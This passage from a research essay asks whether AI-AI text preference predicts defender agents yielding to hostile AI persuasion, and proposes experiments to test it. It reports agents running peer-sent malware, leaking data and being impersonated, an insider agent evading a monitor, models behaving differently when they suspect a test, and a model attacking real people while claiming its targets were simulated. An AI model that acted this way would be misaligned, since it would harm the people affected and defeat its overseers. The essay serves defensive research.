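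On another occasion, agreement between the two agents was a less reliable guide. They received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it as a trick and took each other's verdict as support. But they had checked the story by asking the owner's chat account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email had been true. As in code review, a second copy of the same model adds little protection against a mistake that both copies make.

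Shapira and colleagues caution that these were simple case studies and that a failed attack proves little. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by starting a new private conversation. The researchers also changed their approach as they went and did not record every failure. One success proves that a weakness exists, but without a fixed set of attempts we can't calculate compliance rates for human and AI senders, so we have no AI-sender excess to compare with a bias score.

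## Whether a bias score can forecast behaviour in another setting

The incidents don't show exactly why agents followed one another. A security team might not need that explanation if a bias score could forecast which models give in to hostile AIs. But the score could lack this predictive validity even if AI-AI bias is large and easy to reproduce.

### Averages and differences between models

AI-AI bias is an average tendency, but a bias score can help forecast which models will give in to adversarial persuasion only if it differs between models. If every model chose the AI text 89% of the time, the bias would be real, but a team couldn't use the score to choose which model to install. The differences also have to be related to how easily the models give in. A person's height is easy to measure and hardly changes from day to day, but it wouldn't be useful for forecasting who will fall for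 a fraudulent email.

The usual measure of such a forecast is the correlation between the two scores:

r = covariance of the scores / (standard deviation on test 1 × standard deviation on test 2)

The correlation r is positive when models that score above average on one test tend to do so on the other. A value of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

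AI-AI bias scores are fairly repeatable when models are rerun on the same items. Żatuchin found more than one run for 29 combinations of writer, chooser and kind of item, and the typical gap between runs was 1.2 points, while the five models' rates of choosing GPT-4's product descriptions were spread over 18 points. But because the reruns used the same items, we can't tell from them whether the models would rank the same way on new products, let alone whether that ranking would match their ranking in a security test.

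### Models with both a bias score and a security result

Checking the forecast directly requires models that have been given both kinds of test. The table lists the five models from Laurito and colleagues' shopping experiment and three from Xu and colleagues' CV experiment.

| Model | Bias test | Security result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Products, papers and films | None found |
| GPT-4 | Products, papers and films | None found |
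| Llama 3.1 70B | Products, papers and films | Met 5.8% of unsafe requests from subordinates and 7.9% from superiors |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Products, papers and films | None found |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Products, papers and films | None found |
| GPT-4o | CVs (82 points) | Wrote 2,624 leaking texts, or 2,102 with a privacy instruction |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CVs (72 points) | None found |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CVs (79 points) | Ran malware for 5 of 6 versions sent by a peer |

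This table can't show a meaningful correlation, because the three security results come from three different experiments, on workplace rank, leaks and malware, with one model from each. A second model from each experiment wouldn't help much, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The CV scores also don't strictly measure AI-AI bias, because each model judged its own summaries. Newer defenders such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have security results but came out after both bias experiments.

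Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B also took part in the experiment on dissenting peers, where even a model's confidence when working alone wrongly predicted whether it would yield. There is no direct evidence for or against using a bias score to forecast whether a defender agent will give in to adversarial persuasion.

### Tests that every model fails or passes

The malware experiment would be hard to use even if all 18 of its models had bias scores. By the headline count, the peer attack worked at least once on every model. That result has a standard deviation of zero, and the formula for r divides by the standard deviation, so the correlation is undefined. If three models with bias scores of 10, 30 and 50 points all fail the security test, the best forecast for each is failure, whatever its bias score.

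Counting the attack versions that worked on each model leaves only a little variation between models. On average, a model ran the malware for 4.9 of the six versions.

The same problem arises when every model passes. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and if its rivals come to do as well, that test will no longer distinguish between models. Models can also score nearly the same on bias tests. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten recent models on ten tests of social bias, first about gender and jobs. On one test in which models compare groups, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, and only Gemini 3 Flash clearly differed from the rest.

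How well a bias score forecasts behaviour also depends on which models are compared. On another test, differences between the ten models accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in scores. This rose to 10.8% when the researchers added six older or smaller models. Forecasting would be hardest for a team choosing among the leading models, because their scores differ so little.

### How noise hides a correlation

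Scores can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as which products happened to be in the test. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the items into two halves and checking whether both halves rank the models in the same way. Unreliable tests make a correlation look weaker than it is:

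observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between bias and compliance is 0.5, the bias test has a reliability of 0.6 and the security test has one of 0.7, then

observed r = 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.32

The true correlation would account for 25% of the variation and the observed one for about 10%. The formula holds only if the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If both tests offered a choice between two options and some models tended to pick the first, this tendency could affect both scores and raise or lower the correlation.

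Reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 may be optimistic. The two most reliable tests that Guey and colleagues ran on the recent models reached 0.57 and 0.56, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.28. Two of the other tests had reliabilities of 0.11 and 0.04, which would reduce it to 0.03. Finding no correlation between tests like these would provide almost no evidence about whether the underlying tendencies are connected. Longer tests would help, but until they exist, the security team has only the noisy score, so the reduced correlation is the one that matters for its choice.

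### Social bias inside models and in their applications

Research on social bias in language models has faced the same problem for years, because simple bias tests are much easier to run than tests of applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. A standard test measures, for instance, whether male words lie closer to words about careers and female words closer to words about family. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased on this test, built applications on them, and checked whether the applications' bias changed too.

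Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application that held in all conditions. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun referred to, the correlation was moderately positive for one kind of embedding and absent for another. When the task was to detect hate speech in English, one way of altering the embeddings gave a positive correlation with one measure of bias, and another way gave a negative correlation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models because the researchers changed the bias themselves and observed the effect.

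The two tests may have failed to agree partly because they used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a different bias measure correlated strongly with application bias, but that the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets. A bias score is evidently more likely to forecast behaviour when the two tests share material, and a shopping test shares almost none with an attack on a code reviewer.

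Forecasting has not become easier with newer models, which write whole texts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short artificial tests of gender bias with bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises that the models wrote. Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests but in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks. Picking a model at random would be right in three on average. Results from the realistic tasks didn't match one another well either.

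Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, came closer to testing whether preferences predict actions. Eight models divided 100 points among possible social backgrounds for people with various Chilean surnames. They then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same application appearing under different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions hardly favoured them. Llama 4 Maverick gave elite surnames only 7 more points, but it was the only model whose decisions showed a nominally significant advantage for elite applicants, and that advantage was small.

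Across the eight models, association and decision bias correlated at 0.20. With so few models, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong correlation remains possible. Decision effects were also close to zero in most models, so there was little to predict. It is more certain that a model can have a large association bias and almost no decision bias. The applications contained relevant evidence that the models could use instead of the surname, and a defender's policy and code also contain relevant evidence.

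Guey and colleagues compared ten tests meant to measure social bias and found that they ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), no better than chance. The direction of the bias also changed with the test format. Models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between equal candidates for a job, but the text they wrote freely tended to follow the usual stereotypes.

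Noise could explain why the tests agreed so poorly on such similar models. To check this, Guey and colleagues added the six weaker models, which made several tests more reliable. The tests still ranked the models differently, and the researchers infer that they probably measure different things. This is plausible but not certain, since some tests remained very unreliable and the two most reliable ones were not part of the check. If ten tests of social bias rank models differently, a test of preferences between product descriptions is unlikely to produce the same ranking as a test of resistance to attack.

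### Implicit bias in people

Psychologists have much more data on a similar question in people, whether scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) forecast how people treat members of the groups it covers. The IAT measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. Someone who is faster when "young" and "good" share a response than when "young" and "bad" do gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for the young.

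*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and behaviour, judgements and physical reactions. For tests about Black and White people, the average was 0.24. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues estimated the correlation for those tests at 0.15 and called the IAT a poor predictor.

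Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, attribute most of the gap to which results each side counted. Oswald and colleagues had included correlations that nobody had a theoretical reason to expect. For example, 33 concerned only how people judged or treated White people, and these averaged −0.02. Greenwald and colleagues add that small correlations can matter when they affect many people. In a hypothetical calculation for New York's police, they used the lower estimate of 0.15 to compare a force whose officers all scored well below average with one whose officers all scored well above it. The difference between the yearly number of police stops of Black people and of White people was almost 10,000 smaller in the low-scoring force.

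Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, replied that all the analyses show that IAT scores are poor predictors, and that such calculations rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". Greenwald and Nosek were officers of a non-profit that develops these tests, which is a reason to weigh their defence with some care.

The two sides disagree less about using a test to judge individuals. That use matters most here because a security team wants to pick one model, which is more like judging an individual than estimating the total harm from a large population. Greenwald and colleagues warn against using the IAT to judge individuals, because its reliability over time is only 0.5 to 0.6 and its correlations with behaviour are modest. They calculate that with a correlation of 0.30, about 62% of those who score above the median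 on a test will also be above the median on the outcome, compared with 50% by chance. If a bias score had that correlation, a team would be wrong about nearly four in ten of the models it marked as riskier than most.

The average correlation is also a poor guide to any particular pair of tests. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) combined 217 reports with 36,071 participants and estimated that the correlation in a given case would usually lie between −0.14 and 0.32. The average was 0.37 for studies that set out to test the relationship and closely matched the test to the behaviour, but 0.02 for studies that scored low on these and related features. By this standard, product choices should predict resistance to an attack only weakly, because the tasks, the stakes and the available answers all differ.

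A new test should also improve on existing measures. Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT's own contribution to predicting behaviour was 0.14 after accounting for self-reported attitudes. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* points out that this is about 2% of the variation in behaviour (0.14² = 0.02), even for a perfectly reliable test.

### Stated trust, investment and persuasion between models

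The nearest existing test among AI agents measured trust rather than a preference for AI text. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 and tried to make one copy trust the other. They used friendly small talk, prewritten conversations and instructions describing a long collaboration, in 24 variations. They then measured trust in three ways:

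- **Stated trust:** the model answered 18 questions about how far it could depend on its partner.
- **Investment:** it decided how much of a hypothetical budget, from $10 to $100,000, to entrust to its partner.
- **Persuasion:** its partner argued against its answers to contentious questions and its comparisons of politicians.

All the approaches made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same in every variation. The variations that worked best for one measure were often not the best for another. Small talk combined with trusting instructions increased persuasion the most and investment the least. Across the variations, correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. A developer who asked a model how much it trusted its partner could therefore be misled about how easily the partner could change the model's answers.

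Noise alone is unlikely to explain the strongly negative correlation, because unreliable tests normally push correlations towards zero. Measures of the same kind also agreed well with each other. For instance, the variations that helped persuasion on the contentious questions tended to help with the politicians too. However, Buyl and colleagues measured increases over each model's starting level, and a model that already invested most of its money had little room to invest more.

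These correlations compare ways of building trust, whereas a buyer needs to compare models. The starting levels, before any trust-building, allow a rough comparison of that kind:

| Model | Share of a small budget invested | Success rate of arguments on contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58.3% | 77.6% |

The model that was most generous with its money was the hardest to persuade, and the least generous was the easiest. With three models, the two rankings would be exact opposites by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint. It still counts against the assumption that a model has one level of trust in other AIs that any test will reveal. Buyl and colleagues also found that merely telling a model that its partner was an AI did not increase its trust. They didn't measure AI-AI bias, and a model breaks no rule by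 changing its answer about a politician, so even this experiment is only indirect evidence about whether a bias score can predict which defender agents will give in.

### Capability and release date

If somebody did find a correlation between AI-AI bias and compliance, capability might be responsible for it. More capable models are usually newer, and newer models have often had more training against attacks and have probably read more AI-written text. Suppose that bias and compliance have no connection of their own, but each has a correlation of −0.7 with capability. They would then correlate with each other at

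(−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49

A team could use this correlation to forecast compliance, but an ordinary capability test would forecast it better, and adding the bias score to that test would not improve the forecast. The forecast could also fail for a capable model with little training against attacks.

Capability can hide a real connection too. In the CV experiment, very small models showed much less bias than large ones, while in the persuasion experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models that were weaker at mathematics yielded more. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.6 with bias and −0.6 with compliance, and that among equally capable models bias and compliance correlate at 0.4. The correlation across all models would be

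0.4 × √(1 − 0.6²) × √(1 − 0.6²) + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.256 − 0.36 = −0.10

A study that ignored capability would then suggest that bias offers slight protection, although in equally capable models it goes with more compliance.

The distortion could run in either direction. The weaker models scored as more biased than the recent ones on only two of the six tests that Guey and colleagues gave to both groups. Release date doesn't reliably predict resistance either, since Claude Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor at resisting some kinds of injection.

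Comparing only models of similar capability would reduce the distortion, but it would also narrow the range of scores. One test in the study by Guey and colleagues had a reliability of 0.71 with the weaker models included and 0.39 without them. Researchers can instead keep a wide range of models and adjust for capability statistically, though that requires many more models than the eight in the surname experiment.

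## Experiments that would test the prediction

Four experiments would help show whether AI-AI bias predicts compliance and, if so, why. One varies the message and its sender while keeping the model the same, one compares many models, one changes the bias itself, and one follows a model through its training. Laurito and colleagues have suggested editing models' internal activity to reduce AI-AI bias and recruiting more human judges, and Żatuchin has calculated how many models a study of self-preference needs. Apart from these and the other published methods named below, the designs are new.

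### Varying the writer, label, role and warning

The defender in this experiment works at a simulated company, where it checks requests to release code or share customer records against a written policy. In each of 265 scenarios, somebody asks for something the policy forbids. A person and a language model each write a message for every scenario from the same brief, which fixes the claims, the requested action and the length. The experimenters then vary four factors independently, coding each as −½ or +½:

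| Factor | −½ | +½ |
|---|---|---|
| W, writer | A person | A language model |
| L, label | An employee's name | An AI agent's name |
| R, role | Colleague with no authority over the defender | Supervisor who may assign it work |
| D, warning | None | Instructions say the sender may be hostile |

These make 16 combinations, so a full run takes 265 × 16 = 4,240 trials per model. Half of the AI-written messages carry an employee's name, and half of the human-written messages carry an AI's name. The design includes human supervisors, unlike the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues.

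A program records whether the defender approved each request, so nobody has to interpret its answer. The experimenters also mix in requests that should be approved, because a defender that refused everything would otherwise look perfect. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar check in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They measure a judge's bias only if it picks the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with an obvious winner, since a judge that chose at random would also appear unbiased.

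A logistic model then relates the probability of compliance, p, to the four factors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁W + b₂L + b₃R + b₄D + b₅WL + b₆LR + b₇WD + b₈LD + s

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance, and s allows for some scenarios being harder to resist than others. Each remaining term corresponds to a claim:

| Term | Claim if the term is positive |
|---|---|
| b₁ | AI-written messages get more compliance (style effect) |
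| b₂ | Messages get more compliance under an AI's name (label effect) |
| b₃ | Supervisors get more compliance than colleagues (role effect) |
| b₄ | A warning increases compliance (a useful warning makes this negative) |
| b₅ | AI writing helps more when the label also says AI |
| b₆ | An AI label helps supervisors more than colleagues |
| b₇ | AI writing helps more after a warning |
| b₈ | An AI label helps more after a warning |

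The AI-sender excess is b₂ converted from log-odds into percentage points. But AI-AI bias is a response to style, so whether it predicts that defenders give in to adversarial AI persuasion depends mainly on b₁, b₅ and b₇. For a defender that has a warning and knows the sender is an AI, the effect of AI writing is b₁ + ½b₅ + ½b₇.

If b₁ is 0.5, b₅ is −0.2 and b₇ is −0.8, AI writing multiplies the odds of compliance by e⁰·⁵, or 1.65, on average. But against a warned defender that knows it is dealing with an AI, its effect on the log-odds is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0. An experiment that reported only the average would appear to support the inference, even though AI writing gave no advantage in the case that matters.

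### Human and AI messages of equal quality

Clumsy human messages would make AI writing look more persuasive than it is, so the experimenters should hire people who persuade for a living, such as professional security testers, and pay them more when a message works. The experimenters also need a way to check that the human and AI messages are equally good.

Yang and colleagues developed such a check for pairs of AI-written answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of ten, and a pair counts as equal if its average scores differ by at most 0.25. On deliberately difficult cases, the results agreed with the judgments of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

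People, rather than models, should match the human and AI messages for quality. If models overrate AI prose, a human message that they score as highly as an AI one is probably better, so matching by model scores would remove part of the bias that the experiment is meant to detect. In their validation study, Yang and colleagues had experts sort answers into groups of equal quality, which avoids forcing a choice between answers that are nearly the same.

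Human reviewers should also decide the same requests, because the equivalent of AI-AI bias in a security task would be AI writing influencing models more than it influences people.

Even when human and AI messages are well matched, they may differ in argument as well as style. A follow-up experiment could have a model reword each human message and a person reword each AI message, without changing any claims. If defender agents give in more often to AI-worded messages regardless of who devised the argument, style explains the advantage. If they give in more often to AI-devised arguments regardless of who worded them, content explains it.

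### How many trials the experiment needs

The number of trials depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that defenders comply with 5% of hostile messages under a human name and 8% under an AI name. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of trials in each condition is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

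where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. For 5% and 8%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

This is why the experiment has 265 scenarios. Half of its 4,240 trials include the warning, and these are split evenly between the two labels, which gives 1,060 warned trials per label.

Showing that a warning removes the effect takes more trials. If the label raises compliance from 5% to 8% without a warning and leaves it at 5% with one, the experiment needs about 1,900 trials in each of the four combinations of label and warning. The formula also treats trials as independent, but each message appears in eight of them, so an unusually persuasive message will affect all eight. Extra trials should therefore use new messages rather than repeat the existing ones.

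The size of the experiment also depends on how often defenders comply in general. Here the AI label multiplies the odds of compliance by the same 1.65 in every row:

| Compliance, human name | Compliance, AI name | AI-sender excess | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points | 4,970 |
| 5% | 8% | 3 points | 1,060 |
| 30% | 41% | 11 points | 270 |

To avoid compliance rates near 0% or 100%, the experimenters should run a small pilot and adjust the difficulty of the requests until defenders comply with roughly 30% of them. The resulting rates would not describe a well-protected defender, so the experimenters should repeat the most important comparisons in a realistic setup, which requires larger samples.

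### Comparing bias and excess across models

To compare models, experimenters would give each one a blind choice test and a security test, then correlate the bias scores with the AI-sender excesses. They should also correlate the bias scores with overall compliance, which matters more to somebody choosing a defender.

Human judges matter less here than in the original shopping experiment, because subtracting the same human rate from every model's score doesn't change the correlation. Position bias matters more, and Żatuchin recommends recording the chosen text's position in every trial so that researchers can account for it statistically.

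After allowing for unreliable tests, a true correlation of 0.5 could appear as 0.32 (0.324 before rounding). The number of independent models needed to detect this, with the same power and false-alarm rate as before, is

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)))]²

With r = 0.324, the denominator is 0.336 and n is about 73 models. If each model faces 1,060 messages under each label, the security test takes about 155,000 trials. Even 1,060 messages per label may be too few, because an excess calculated from rates of about 5% and 8% has a standard error of 1.1 points. The measured excesses have a reliability of about 0.78 if the true excesses have a standard deviation of 2 points across models, and about 0.47 if the standard deviation is 1 point.

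Testing 73 models is feasible. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave sentence-completion prompts to 77 models. But finding 73 independent ones is much harder, because models from one family share training data and methods. If families have m models each, and models in the same family correlate at ρ₁ on bias and ρ₂ on the excess, then N models are worth roughly

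N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂]

independent ones. With 77 models in families of about five, and correlations of 0.7 on both measures, that is 77 / 2.96 = 26. A study of this size could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.53 or more.

In Żatuchin's calculations for a related test, adding models also raises statistical power more efficiently than adding trials. With five models judging one another's texts, raising the number of trials per pairing from 200 to 3,000 would increase the power to detect a five-point self-preference from 66% to 85%. Eight models with 200 trials per pairing would reach 86% with far fewer trials in total.

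Researchers would also have to adjust for capability, since Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often had stronger self-preference. In a convincing test of the prediction, researchers would use one group of models to derive a rule for predicting compliance from bias scores. They would publish the rule, then apply it to models released later, including ones from new families.

### Raising and lowering the bias

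To test for a causal link, experimenters could adapt existing methods of changing a model's preferences, most of which target self-preference.

One method is activation steering. As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. Experimenters record these lists when the model shows a behaviour and when it doesn't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations in later runs makes the behaviour more or less likely, without retraining the model.

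Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was really better. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed when the model did not know who had written the summaries during steering:

| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's |
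|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with averaged activations | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering reversed nearly all of the unjustified choices but also most of the justified ones, so it seems to have pushed the model away from its own text regardless of the text's quality. A prompt that reminded the model of the bias corrected none of the unjustified choices.

A model steered this way would make a poor judge, but it could still be useful in an experiment that only needs the preference to change. Experimenters would need a new vector, because *Breaking the Mirror* built its vector from pairs in which AIs wrote both summaries. They would build the new one from harmless pairs of human and AI product descriptions, by comparing the model's activations when it picks each kind. They could then add it at several strengths and in both directions to see whether compliance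 rises and falls with the bias.

Preference training is a second way to change the bias. The experimenters would train one set of copies of a model to prefer the human descriptions, another to prefer the AI ones, and a third on randomly chosen winners. Each set should contain several copies, because two training runs on the same data can turn out differently. None of the training material would mention security. If steering and training produced the same change in compliance, that change would be less likely to be a side effect of one method.

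The main difficulty is side effects. A vector meant to reduce AI-AI bias could make the defender refuse more of everything, and compliance would then fall because of general refusal rather than reduced bias. *STR: Supervised Transcoder Replacement for Reducing Steering Side Effects* (2026) concludes from earlier work that researchers must evaluate a steering vector's intended effect separately from its effects on other behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) offers a benchmark for measuring how steering one behaviour affects others across nine areas of safety, including refusal.

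Testing human-written messages as well as AI-written ones helps to separate these explanations. These figures are invented:

| Situation | Compliance, AI-written messages | Compliance, human-written messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8% | 5% |
| Lower bias removes the advantage of AI writing | 5% | 5% |
| A side effect makes the model refuse more of everything | 5% | 3% |

Compliance with AI-written messages falls to 5% in both of the lower rows, so a test with only those messages could not distinguish the two. The experimenters should also try random vectors of the same size, in case any disturbance of the activations makes the defender more cautious.

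### Following one model through its training

The bias and compliance might change at different stages of training. Some developers of open models publish copies saved after several stages, such as initial text prediction, training on conversations and safety training. Researchers could test each copy for both tendencies.

The earliest copy may not follow an instruction to recommend a product, so the researchers can adapt the sentence completion method that Hu and colleagues used. They can show the model both descriptions, add an unfinished sentence such as "The better product is", and compare the probabilities it gives to the two names. They should use this method at every stage so that the scores are comparable. Compliance tests can begin only once the model can work as an agent.

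Hu and colleagues give some reason to expect AI-AI bias to change during later training. Nearly all the models without later training favoured their own group when completing prompts such as "We are", but only some of the models with it did. These were social biases rather than a preference for AI text, so they don't show whether AI-AI bias would increase or decrease.

If bias and compliance fell together, the result would be hard to interpret, because four stages contain only three changes. Two unrelated scores that each rise or fall at random would move in the same direction all three times about one time in eight.

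The researchers could get better evidence by taking two copies of a model from just before safety training, then training one on the safety material and the other on an equal amount of harmless conversation. Any difference between the two would come from the safety material rather than from further training in general. Repeating this with several model families would show whether the pattern is specific to one developer's methods.

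### Persuaders that adapt

Fixed messages are good for measuring causes but underestimate what a determined attacker can achieve by adapting. Ju and colleagues trained their insider on records of past debates to predict how the honest agents would respond. In each round, it drafted several messages and sent the one it predicted would have the most effect. A monitoring model flagged it in only 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the strongest earlier attack.

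If such an attacker practised separately for every combination in the factorial experiment, it might learn to cite a procedure when it has an AI's name and to appeal to friendship when it has a person's. The measured label effect would then include the effect of the different arguments. The result would still be useful to a security team, because real attackers can make the same adjustment.

The experiment therefore needs two sets of trials. The first would use fixed messages to isolate the effects of writing style, label, role and warning. In the second, human and AI attackers would get the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and could change their approach after each refusal. If AI attackers outperformed humans only in the second set, their advantage would probably come from searching for arguments more effectively, and a test of style preferences would be the wrong way to forecast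 it.

### Models that suspect a test

A defender that recognises it is in an experiment may behave better than it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), a December report by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test where a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. It is less clear how much such suspicions change behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how the choices changed.

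*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling the agents they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

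A result from the same month seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line described the benchmark as one that "measures agent behaviour", which hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it is a test. The two results may therefore be compatible, though peralice calls this work very tentative and tried the line in only one environment.

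In an experiment on AI-AI bias, hiding the purpose from the agents may thus matter more than hiding that they are being tested. A sentence stating that a human or an AI wrote the message would reveal the purpose. The experimenters should instead put the sender's identity where it would normally appear, such as in an account name or signature, and place the hostile requests among many routine ones. They could also randomly vary whether the agents are told the true purpose, a false purpose or no purpose, then check whether the effect of the sender's label changes.

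Simply discarding the trials in which a defender expresses suspicion would be a mistake. Defenders may be more suspicious of a hostile message under one label than the other, so the remaining trials would no longer be comparable between labels.

Suspicion can also push compliance towards zero. Suppose a defender would comply with 5% of messages sent under a human name and 8% of those sent under an AI name, but suspects a test in 90% of trials and refuses every time it does. The observed rates would be 0.5% and 0.8%, and telling them apart would take about 11,300 trials per condition instead of 1,060.

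If a defender gives in to persuasion, that is evidence of a weakness even when it suspects a test. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside an AISI hacking evaluation by tampering with software they might install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. A defender that approves a forbidden request because "this is only a test" might make the same mistake in real use, so the experimenters should count the approval as a failure. A refusal is weaker evidence of safety if the defender suspects a test.

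### Possible results and their meaning

| Result | What it would mean for the inference |
|---|---|
| AI writing increases compliance even among warned defenders that know the sender is an AI | The preference for AI style extends to defenders in the hardest case, though a bias score may still fail to rank them |
| AI writing increases compliance only without a warning | The inference may hold for unprotected agents but fails for defenders with a suitable warning |
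| AI writing makes little difference, but the sender's role makes a large one | Defenders give in to authority rather than AI prose, so a bias score measures the wrong thing |
| An AI label reduces compliance | AI attackers would do better to pose as people, and the inference fails for senders that declare themselves |
| Bias and the AI-sender excess correlate, but not among equally capable models | A capability test would forecast the excess about as well |
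| They still correlate among equally capable models, but changing the bias does not change compliance | The score could help to choose a defender, but reducing the bias would not protect it |
| Lowering the bias reduces compliance with AI-written messages but not human-written ones | The bias and compliance probably share a cause, as the strongest form of the inference claims |
| Lowering the bias reduces compliance with both kinds of message equally | The change probably affected refusal in general, so there is no evidence of a shared cause |
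| Safety training reduces compliance but leaves the bias unchanged | A finished model's bias score could miss most of what makes it resistant |
| Defenders refuse nearly everything, or approve nearly everything, in every condition | The test can't support or refute the inference and needs requests of a different difficulty |
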